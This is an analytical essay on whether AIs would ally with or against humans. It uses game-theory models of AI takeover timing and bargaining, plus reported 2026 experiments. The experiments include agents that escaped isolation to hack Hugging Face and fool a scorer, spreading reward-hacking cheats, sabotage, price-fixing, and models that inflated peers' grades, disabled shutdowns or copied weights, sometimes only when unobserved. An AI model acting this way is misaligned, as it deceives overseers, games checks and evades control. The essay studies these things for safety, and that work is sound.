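A human who pays an AI to inform on other AIs has already formed a small alliance with it. Some people think such alliances would be ordinary in a world with many AIs. They expect any serious conflict to have humans and AIs on both sides, rather than being a war between humans and AIs.

### Humans on both sides

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI models, has argued for this view in several online discussions. He expects AIs to come into conflict with each other, as humans do, and humans to side with different AIs. He thinks misalignment would not be the main concern in such a conflict, because AIs would just be additional agents with their own values. Humans already live mostly in peace with strangers who don't share all their values. Barnett thinks wars usually happen because the institutions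 that keep the peace have broken down.

One of these discussions considered an AI that escapes from OpenAI and allies with North Korea. Barnett suggested that this AI might be aligned with North Korea, which other countries would dislike for ordinary political reasons. The person he was debating replied that OpenAI had presumably not wanted the AI to escape, so a technical solution to misalignment would have prevented the problem. Resolving every human conflict, so that the AI had nobody to join, would also have prevented it but is probably much harder.

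An AI that shared the North Korean government's goals would be a loyal weapon, but one that only needed computers would have no reason to stay loyal once it could get them elsewhere. Barnett's opponent agreed that rogue AIs and some humans might oppose other AIs and other humans, but expected many of the AIs that had not gone rogue to be misaligned too, and thought they might not care much which side won. Even a government that picked the winning side would then be at risk from its AI ally. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs on opposing sides make a deal against their hosts' interests.

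Barnett doubts that AIs would be united enough to do this. In April 2024 he commented on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Barnett pointed out that some subset of humanity owns more than 99% of the world's wealth and could take over the world if its members united. They don't, largely because they aren't coordinated, and AIs might not be either. He added that someone who invents a gun has little power over people who also have guns, and that a very intelligent AI would have little power in a world full of such AIs. Dung replied that a unified agent with enough power and no concern for others would plausibly try to take control. He found it hard to predict what would happen if the AIs were less unified or cared somewhat about humans.

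Barnett hopes the law will protect humans. In his view, AIs could earn wages and own property, and they would have a reason to respect human property because each AI will eventually be obsolete and want the same protection. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated this with him, doubted that a society of AIs would have much incentive to protect people who consumed a lot and produced very little, and cited what happened to landlords after communist takeovers.

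If Barnett is right, humans will be divided whether or not any AI tries to divide them. Existing conflicts make it less likely that all human groups would act as a cartel in dealing with AIs. His argument gives some reason to think that a divided humanity could be safe, but only while courts and governments can still enforce the rules against the most powerful AIs.

### Safety in numbers

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine a world of several powerful AIs more formally in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They assume that the AIs seek power and will eventually become superintelligent, and ask whether one will defeat all the others. They tentatively think humans would be safer if none did.

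The argument for this view uses a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single AI defeats the rest, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics, even if most of the AIs were misaligned.

If each of 20 AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88%. If all 20 came from the same training method and were therefore either all aligned or all misaligned, that chance would still be 10%. One aligned AI among 20 might also be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs might also fight long wars in which humans die as bystanders, but they think several AIs would be safer than one if such wars are rare.

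Whether several AIs survive depends on three lengths of time in their model. One is how long the first AI needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival. The others are how long the rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far it lags behind the first AI. The rival starts late, so its defence is ready only after the lag and the defence time have both passed. The first AI therefore wins if

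attack time < lag + defence time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out two cases in which the times are uncertain and the figures below are averages. The unit could be days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag plus defence time | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | About 0.3% |

In the first case, the attack is ready long before the rival has started. In the second, the rival finishes its defence on day 18 and the attack comes on day 30. A rival that needs longer to defend itself than the first AI needs to attack will lose, however small the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defence will often take longer, at least when both sides have spent little. A defender has to find nearly all of its weaknesses, because an attacker needs only one that it missed. Defence may gain the advantage as spending grows.

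The same attack could succeed against some rivals and fail against others. Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 15. The first AI to start preparing would then defeat any rival more than 15 days behind. The leading American developers now release flagship models within days of each other, while the best open-weight models trail by months. Release dates are a poor guide to when an AI could first launch an attack, but if the gaps were similar, the leading developers' AIs might be able to defend against each other while all the others lost. Countries that relied on open-weight models would then have no AI able to protect them.

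An AI that could attack might still decide not to. Suppose victory is worth 1 to it, leaving its rival alone is worth 0.4, and a failed attack is worth 0.3. It should attack if it has more than about a 14% chance of winning. If a failed attack would instead destroy it, an outcome worth 0, it should attack only if its chance is above 40%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to attack in almost every case unless failure would leave them much worse off.

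Having more AIs makes attacks less attractive. An AI with an 80% chance of beating any one rival has only about a 33% chance of beating five, if the contests are independent. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, since an attack by the real leader could destroy it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would therefore like AIs to be uncertain about each other's capabilities. They are less sure about encouraging more projects to build such AIs, because this would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build them, or to find and disable the dangerous ones.

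The model doesn't include humans as a party, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think it suits a conflict between AIs and humans. But human help could change all three times. A government could give a lagging AI more computing power, protect its data centre or cut off its rival's electricity. AIs that feared each other would therefore have good reason to compete for human allies. Governments might get better terms from several competing AIs than from one, as customers do when a monopolist gets a competitor. Having more AIs also makes it less likely that one will rule a divided humanity, but more AIs would have a reason to divide humans, because each would try to keep human support away from the others.

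### AIs that cannot afford to wait

Many accounts of AI takeover involve an AI that spends years gathering money, knowledge and influence before it acts. One objection is that such an AI would face a growing number of competitors. If AIs want incompatible things and each wants everything, they threaten each other as well as humans, and the result would be a fight of all against all that only one can win.

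Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today, and this chance doubles every year. It is the only AI at first, but the number of AIs grows by 50% a year, and each would have an equal chance of winning a fight among them after humanity's defeat. The AI should wait between six and seven years to attack, when it is certain to defeat humanity and has about a 7% chance of then defeating the other AIs. If instead its chance of defeating humanity grows by 50% a year and the number of AIs doubles, its chance of defeating both falls by a quarter every year, so it should attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail.

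The AIs that are worst at improving themselves would therefore attack soonest, while they still made many mistakes. Their own successors might also threaten them, because an AI's goals may change slightly when its developer updates it, and the old version may get nothing it wants if the new one wins.

Humans would then see many failed attacks before facing a competent one, and could improve their defences. They would need to do so quickly, because if 100 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. The AIs might also help humans stop whichever AI was closest to winning. But an AI that wanted more time could secretly get a rival to carry out an attack that killed hundreds or thousands of people, hoping that frightened governments would block the release of new AIs.

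The argument is weaker if AIs with different goals can agree to share, like the AIs in Yudkowsky's example of staples and paperclips. Even AIs that planned to fight later might work together first. Suppose each gets 50 if both wait and gather strength, 51 if it strikes first while the other waits, 10 if the other strikes first, and 20 if both strike. Striking is always better, but only by 1 if the other AI waits. If striking also lowered an AI's payoff by 2, perhaps because other AIs would stop trusting it, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each AI does best to wait if the other waits. Cooperation would still be fragile, because each AI would wait only if it thought the other was at least 89% likely to wait.

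Carl Shulman expected AIs to bargain with human factions mainly when they had to move early, before they had hardware of their own. If competition forced many AIs to move early, governments would get more offers, but from less capable AIs. Each offer should therefore be less dangerous, and a government that had watched several such alliances go wrong would have good reason to refuse the next. But more offers also make it more likely that some desperate government will accept one.

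### When a deal beats war

Fighting is wasteful, so AIs and humans might prefer to negotiate. In his exchange with Dung, Barnett argues that economic models of war do not generally predict war just because two parties want different things. Parties with enough information and a way to negotiate usually do better by compromising, and he sees no reason why AIs would be different.

Wei Dai replied, also below Leong's post, that economists still disagree about what causes wars, so their models are worth considering but not deferring to. Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes up the same question. He introduced it in an online post of the same name, where he said that a comment thread between the two men had partly inspired it. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power, since a far stronger AI would have little reason to bargain.

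In the standard bargaining model of war, two parties dispute a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war does not destroy. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each can then expect to get 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, from fighting. Any agreement that gives both more than 0.4 is better for both than war, and such agreements are possible because peace preserves the 0.2 that war would destroy.

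A deal can be better than war and still be terrible for humans. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed 5% of everything, war would be worth about 0.94 of the original total to the AI and 0.01 to humans. The AI would never need to leave humans more than 0.06. Humans can bargain only for what the AI would lose by fighting them, and that loss may shrink over time.

Goldstein thinks AIs and humans could go to war anyway. They might disagree about who would win, as in an example from Wei Dai in which an AI faction puts its chance of winning at 99% and humans put theirs at 50%. If war would destroy 20% of everything, the AI faction would expect to get about 79% of the original total by fighting, and humans would expect 40%. Each side would demand at least that much in a deal, and the two demands add up to more than 100%. With these estimates, a deal is possible only if both sides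 expect war to destroy at least about a third of everything.

Goldstein expects disagreements like this because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has ever fought such a war. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. Many humans might not accept that AIs could fight at all, and so might treat their own victory as certain. Barnett granted that human irrationality could lead to war, but noted that humans are already irrational and most live in peace at any given time. Wei Dai answered that people have much more evidence about human wars than they would about a war with AIs.

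Even if both sides agreed about the odds, they might not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, and a war at any time would destroy 20% of what is at stake. If humans care equally about each of the next ten years, fighting now is worth 0.4 a year to them, or 4 in total. The AI could offer them everything this year, but from next year war would be worth 0.72 a year to the AI, so it would not leave humans more than 0.28. Humans could therefore count on at most 1 + 9 × 0.28, or 3.52, from peace, so they should fight now. The AI would promise them more in later years, but they would have no reason to believe it.

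Goldstein worries most about sudden improvements in AI, because parties can sometimes adjust a bargain to a gradual change in power. Some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that agreed to have an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

A war might also grow because neither side knew where the other would stop. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by recognising obvious boundaries, called focal points, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. This is another stag hunt, so each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. An AI might have no cities or civilians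 for humans to spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

To prevent these failures, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and perhaps a territory for AIs, so that a war would have borders. His call for better tests conflicts with the proposal in *The Polarity Problem* to keep AIs uncertain about each other. The recommendations differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed in that paper that AIs would not bargain. Uncertainty can deter an AI from attacking, but it can also cause negotiations to fail.

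### Several governments at the table

Goldstein mostly treats humanity as one party, but an AI that could bargain separately with each government might pay humans much less. Suppose two states, A and B, together have a 50% chance of defeating an AI, and war would again destroy 20% of what is at stake. Together they can insist on 0.4, or 0.2 each. But if B became the AI's host and fought on its side, A would have only a 5% chance of winning, and war would be worth 0.04 to it. The AI could offer B 0.25 to change sides, which is more than B would get with A, and A would have to settle for little more than 0.04. The AI would then pay about 0.29 instead of 0.4, without a war. The bargaining model therefore gives a reason to expect less war, but humans could still be just as divided.

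B's 0.25 is safe only while the AI needs B. After A has given up most of what it had, B can no longer threaten to rejoin a strong partner, and the AI may renegotiate. B could ask for lasting protection in advance, but B would need some way to enforce it.

Having more governments also creates more chances for a mistake. If each of ten governments had an independent 10% chance of badly overestimating its strength, the chance that at least one did so would be about 65%. One such government could start a war that the other nine would have avoided by negotiating.

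If a state hosted an AI, a preventive attack on the AI would also be an attack on that state. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous. A government that bombed an AI's data centre for the same reason would turn a conflict between humans and an AI into a war between humans, with the AI on one side. But the host's borders, cities and civilians would restore some of the focal points missing from a war with an AI alone. These would restrain the host's army more reliably than they would restrain the AI, which might not care what happened to the host's people.

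The AI could also be the one left out. Suppose any two of A, B and the AI could overpower the third and divide everything between them. No division is stable, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the winners a larger share to change sides. If A and B agreed to take half each, the AI could offer B 60%, and A could then offer the AI half instead of its remaining 40%. This is close to the world Barnett describes, in which the line between humans and AIs has no special importance. A and B could protect themselves by making a binding promise never to deal with the AI, but they would have to trust each other more than either trusted the AI's offers.

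Some of Goldstein's proposals would deliberately create mixed coalitions. He suggests giving AIs political and legal rights within human states, so that each identifies with its own country rather than with a government of AIs. He also suggests building AIs in many different ways, so that they find it harder to act together. If this worked, AIs would be less able to unite against humans, but an AI loyal to one country might be more willing to fight another. Human governments would cause more of the division, and AIs would make existing rivalries between those governments more dangerous.

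Goldstein's proposal to encourage trade has a similar drawback. He suggests letting AIs own property and make contracts, because trade gives AIs and humans more to lose from a war. But an AI with property could also pay lobbyists, officials and whole governments without breaking any agreement. People whose income depended on the AI would have good reason to oppose a common front, even if they didn't trust it.

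Goldstein also worries that AIs might win a civil war in a weak state and set up their own government. He suggests that other countries could promise in advance to intervene. A misaligned AI looking for its first host country might choose a weak state, so the promise could block one of its easiest routes to power. The promise would be credible only if the governments making it were prepared to act together, even when one of them would rather have the new AI state as an ally.

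## Whether AIs would cooperate with each other better than rival humans do

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to unite against humans, Drexler thinks developers can prevent this, and Barnett expects AIs to quarrel as people do. Nobody can test these predictions on superintelligent AIs, but researchers learned a lot in 2026 about how current AI agents treat each other. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.

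Most of the evidence concerns copies of one model, which have the same weights and therefore similar habits. There is much less evidence about models from rival developers, which the plan to set AIs against each other mainly relies on. Agents can also act together without the joint plan against humans that Yudkowsky fears. They may copy a bad habit, or help each other because it helps with their own tasks.

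### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered while looking for a way to cheat that they could leave each other messages.

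*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

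The agents divided the work, took assignments from a few coordinators, and passed on their notes when their time was running out. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have done even with much more time. The agents also got in each other's way. One complained that somebody had overwritten its files after it told the others to wait, and another gave the group about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead.

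On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that agents were using for messages, which erased everything they had written there. Two days later, newly started agents were exchanging messages again. People who want to divide AIs usually assume that developers decide which AIs can communicate, but these agents got around OpenAI's decision.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of the records found between three and six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so they probably did not decide independently. If 1,200 agents had decided independently and none had reported, that would suggest each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting. In the earlier example with 20 AIs, each extra plotter made humans safer because it might inform on the others, but a thousand copies that all reason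 alike may provide hardly more safety than one.

This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI hadn't offered the agents a reward for informing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The agents most likely to report the others may therefore never have seen the messages.

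### Why the agents helped each other

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The table lists the main reasons, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
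| To get shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The agents aimed to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They wrongly believed that it would check their records for cheating. They often reasoned about getting past automatic checks but rarely about hiding from people. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues therefore mostly describe agents helping each other with a task. The agents ignored their developer's limits to get a passing score, but they showed no sign of planning to take power from humans.

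The agents were also not rivals, because one agent's success took nothing from the others, and a trick that worked for one would probably work for all. Rival governments would cooperate much more easily under those conditions.

In *Help peer*, Goedecke takes the incident as evidence against solidarity. He quotes an agent that saw no direct benefit in helping another but thought the group might find something it could use. He considers this ordinary self-interest and thinks it suggests that models don't regard other copies' tasks as their own. He expects such agents to compete as destructively as humans do.

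Some of the records fit his view less well. Several agents shared discoveries they said would not help them, and a few called this altruistic. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the other agents useful information. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the results could save hundreds.

However, the volunteers usually had little to lose, because they already expected to fail or were close to the end of their time. An agent that gives up so little needs only slight goodwill towards the others to volunteer. Suppose it thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment has a 10% chance of helping 100 others to pass. Volunteering loses it 0.05 expected passes and gains the others 10, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than 0.5% of its own. An agent with a 90%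 chance of passing, whose experiment had a 10% chance of helping one other agent, would have to value that agent's success at more than nine times its own.

Training may explain some of the goodwill. Developers train models to work as subagents, which carry out jobs for other agents. Redwood Research suggests that this may produce a general habit of doing what other agents ask and copying what they do. If so, the agents were deferring to whoever seemed to be in charge rather than conspiring. The habit might extend to models from rival developers, since a request looks much the same whoever sends it.

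It would also make a group of AIs easy to infiltrate. One agent on the message board accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, which prove that two messages come from the same sender. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, though one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A key also can't show whether its owner is an AI or a human investigator. Forged messages, which an AI might use to make governments suspect each other, could therefore work against AIs too.

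About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and almost all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The incident is good evidence that copies can work together on a large scale, and some evidence that two models from one developer can, but it doesn't show whether rival developers' models can. Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, so one of the models involved in the attack did much of the investigation. They didn't catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

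### A habit that spreads

Agents can also worsen each other's behavior without helping each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing the expected answer into the code, and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish.

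Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' work, including whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of these agents, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%.

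This is a shared habit rather than an alliance, since an agent that copied a cheat did nothing for the agent it copied. Agents cheated about as often when the cheater recommended its method in the team chat (53 of 84) as when it kept quiet (54 of 84). They seemed to respond to a working example and to the sign that the check had accepted it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

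The habit sometimes wore off quickly. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In another experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Ending conversations more often might be an easy way to stop bad habits from building up.

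Honest agents also influenced others. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A developer that relied on AIs to warn each other would need the warning to arrive before the misbehaviour had succeeded.

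One of Vaid's experiments bears directly on Yudkowsky's story of a designer and a checker that secretly agree to share the universe. An AI reviewer, a copy of the same model as the workers, decided whether to accept each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This shows that having the same weights isn't enough to make one AI cover up for another. The experiment doesn't rule out a bargain, though, because the reviewer had nothing to gain from leniency, unlike Yudkowsky's checker. After the review, 59 of the 172 workers that saw the cheat still cheated themselves, though it was nearly always marked as rejected.

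The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. In later ones, every other OpenAI model that Vaid tried also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open-weight models from other developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A tendency shared by one developer's models may therefore be absent from a rival's. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so no developer's models are consistently more honest than its rivals'.

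### Copies with conflicting orders

Copies of the same model don't always cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and lock each other out.

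Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and the outcomes differed. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic doesn't attribute the difference simply to intelligence, because its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace.

The fights count against the idea that copies automatically share a goal, since these agents had identical weights but followed the different orders they were given. The truces are less reassuring, because in several runs the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. Like the colonial powers in Ruthenis's story, they settled a dispute by trading away the interests of people who weren't there. The stakes were trivial, and in many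 of the truces the agents also asked a human to step in, but a more dangerous bargain could work the same way.

Anthropic also found that copies often act alike without discussing it. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave part of a shared project the same name. Two of the 30 agents picked at random would have matched more than a third of the time. This somewhat supports Ruthenis's suggestion that similar AIs could agree on a plan without a conversation.

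However, AIs that act alike don't necessarily cooperate well. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which badly reduced their rewards. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, each tried to get in first by sending constant requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which 117 succeeded. A plot that needed similar AIs to take turns or play different parts might fail because they all made the same mistake at once.

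In a simulated market, similarity did help the agents at other people's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell products with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Drexler recommends limiting what AIs can tell each other, but that may not be enough if they can see what the others do. The sellers colluded against their customers, although each sought only its own profit and none was trying to escape human control.

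### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, provides the strongest sign of loyalty between AIs. The researchers gave a model a routine job, such as grading another model's work or clearing out old files. If it did the job properly, the other model would fail its review and be shut down, or its weights would be deleted. The model had no instructions to prevent this and was told only how well the two had worked together in the past.

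*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI model by inflating its grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another computer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. In some cases a model cheated on the grading only when it thought people weren't watching. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead objected openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The models also protected partners that had been uncooperative, though less often.

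These models deceived people for the sake of another AI, which goes beyond copying a habit or getting help with a task. But the models had no joint plan, and the protected model made no request and promised nothing in return. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that has made models' reluctance to cause harm too broad.

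A later experiment makes it less likely that the models were loyal to AIs in particular. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the study with five of the models and confirmed the general effect, although some rates differed substantially, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. It then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. With samples of this size, the experiment could have missed a modest preference for AIs, but probably not a strong one.

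So the models may be reluctant to get a colleague dismissed. That would undermine the case for a natural alliance of AIs against humans, because a model that sides with whoever it has worked well with might also side with people. It would still make models unreliable supervisors, since an AI that inflates a dangerous model's grades does the same damage whether it acts from solidarity or kindness. The strict reviewer in Vaid's experiment was judging code, with no shutdown at stake. Developers might get more honest reviews if they gave the reviewer no history with the AI under review and didn't mention what would happen if that AI failed.

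### Models from rival developers

None of these studies found models from rival developers plotting together against humans. The best evidence on how such models treat each other comes from simple games played only for points.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. The models scored similarly in games that only required them to coordinate. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the least cooperative model cooperated 1.5% of the time and the most cooperative 71.5%. Anthropic's models all fell between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%.

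A pact holds only if its least willing member cooperates, so one that included a model near the bottom of this range would rarely hold. A mixed group of AIs would probably include some models that are unlikely to cooperate, as people who want to divide AIs hope. But a model that readily betrays other AIs might betray humans just as readily, and humans would have to rely on it to keep its side of a bargain.

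A model's instructions can have more effect on whether it cooperates than which developer made it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared how often models' strategies cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the prompt asked for an aggressive attitude and when it asked for a cooperative one.

| Model | Cooperation when both sides are aggressive | Cooperation when both sides are cooperative |
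|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 100% |

Whoever writes the instructions therefore has much control over whether these models cooperate. This control helps humans only if the AIs still follow instructions, and a misaligned AI might follow them in a game but not when it had a real chance to gain power.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner, but in only 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated more than people did in both conditions. Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, cooperated every time, and the cooperation rate of Google's Gemma fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed.

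On these figures, AIs cooperate with strangers more than humans do. But the human pattern may be harder for a divider to exploit. People cooperated more when they could punish betrayal later, as the two states in the earlier repeated game could. A player that cooperates whatever happens can't deter betrayal. A prisoner's dilemma also has no third party who bribes one player to betray the other, so we can't tell from these results how well the models would resist a divider.

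The best evidence that rival AIs could ally comes from research on similarity. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), AI agents typically defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but signs that the other player is similar to them can lead them to cooperate. The paper also cites an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence of what others will do. Such reasoning can make a reward for informers ineffective, as in the earlier example with two AIs.

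Copies of one model could easily be similar enough to cooperate with each other. Models from rival developers might be too, because the developers use overlapping training data, but each model would need some way to learn how similar the other was. Developers could withhold that information only while they control what the AIs know about each other, and after the Hugging Face break-in they can't assume they have that control.

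## Whether rival humans would accept an AI as an ally

An AI that escaped with no computers of its own would need some group of people to host it, however well it cooperated with other AIs. No government has openly faced that choice yet. To predict how one would choose, people often look at cases where a dangerous human outsider joined one side of a local conflict. The best known is the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which Shulman mentioned to Patel.

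### Cortés and Tlaxcala

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec Empire had several million subjects, and over 200,000 people lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake. Cortés was also in trouble with his own side, because the governor of Cuba had withdrawn permission for the expedition.

Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state east of the Aztec capital. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that Tlaxcala had kept out of the Aztec empire for decades. By 1519, Aztec territory surrounded it, and the Aztecs restricted its trade. The Tlaxcalans still fought the Spaniards when they first met that September. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, thought the Spaniards would probably have died there if two senior Tlaxcalan lords hadn't persuaded their commander to ally with Cortés.

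The alliance survived a harder test the next summer, when the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, many of them wounded, without their cannons. Aztec envoys proposed a common front, promising the Tlaxcalans peace and prosperity if they killed the Spaniards or handed them over. The Tlaxcalans could easily have agreed, but they refused. According to *The Reconquest of Mexico* (Fitch, 2004), they helped the Spaniards treat their wounds, and Cortés then had boats built in pieces in Tlaxcala for an attack across the lake.

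The Tlaxcalans bargained hard over the terms of this help. By the usual account, they asked for the city of Cholula, an equal share of the spoils, a fortress in Tenochtitlan and permanent freedom from tribute, and Cortés agreed to everything.

The final siege of Tenochtitlán lasted from late May to 13 August 1521. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, estimates that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* also gives a figure of about 1,000 Spaniards at the end of the siege, and says they made up less than 1% of the attackers. The two estimates are consistent if there were more than 99,000 allies. With only 80,000, the Spanish share would have been about 1.2%, so the disagreement is small. All head counts of sixteenth-century armies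 are rough.

In late June, the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, roughly a tenth of the Spanish force at the time. Most of the Spaniards' allies, tens of thousands of warriors, then went home. They came back in July, when hunger and disease had weakened the city and the defenders were retreating. They seem to have kept reassessing which side would win.

### What the allies gained and what they could not know

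Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of their allies' lands too. This is broadly right, but it took a long time, and some allies did much better than others. According to Oxford University Press, the Spaniards were very far from controlling Mexico when the city fell, and Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, looked ready to dominate the region. For another 26 years, Spaniards fought wars in and around the former empire, still outnumbered by their local allies. In 1521, a Tlaxcalan could reasonably have thought that the risk of allying with the Spaniards had been worth taking.

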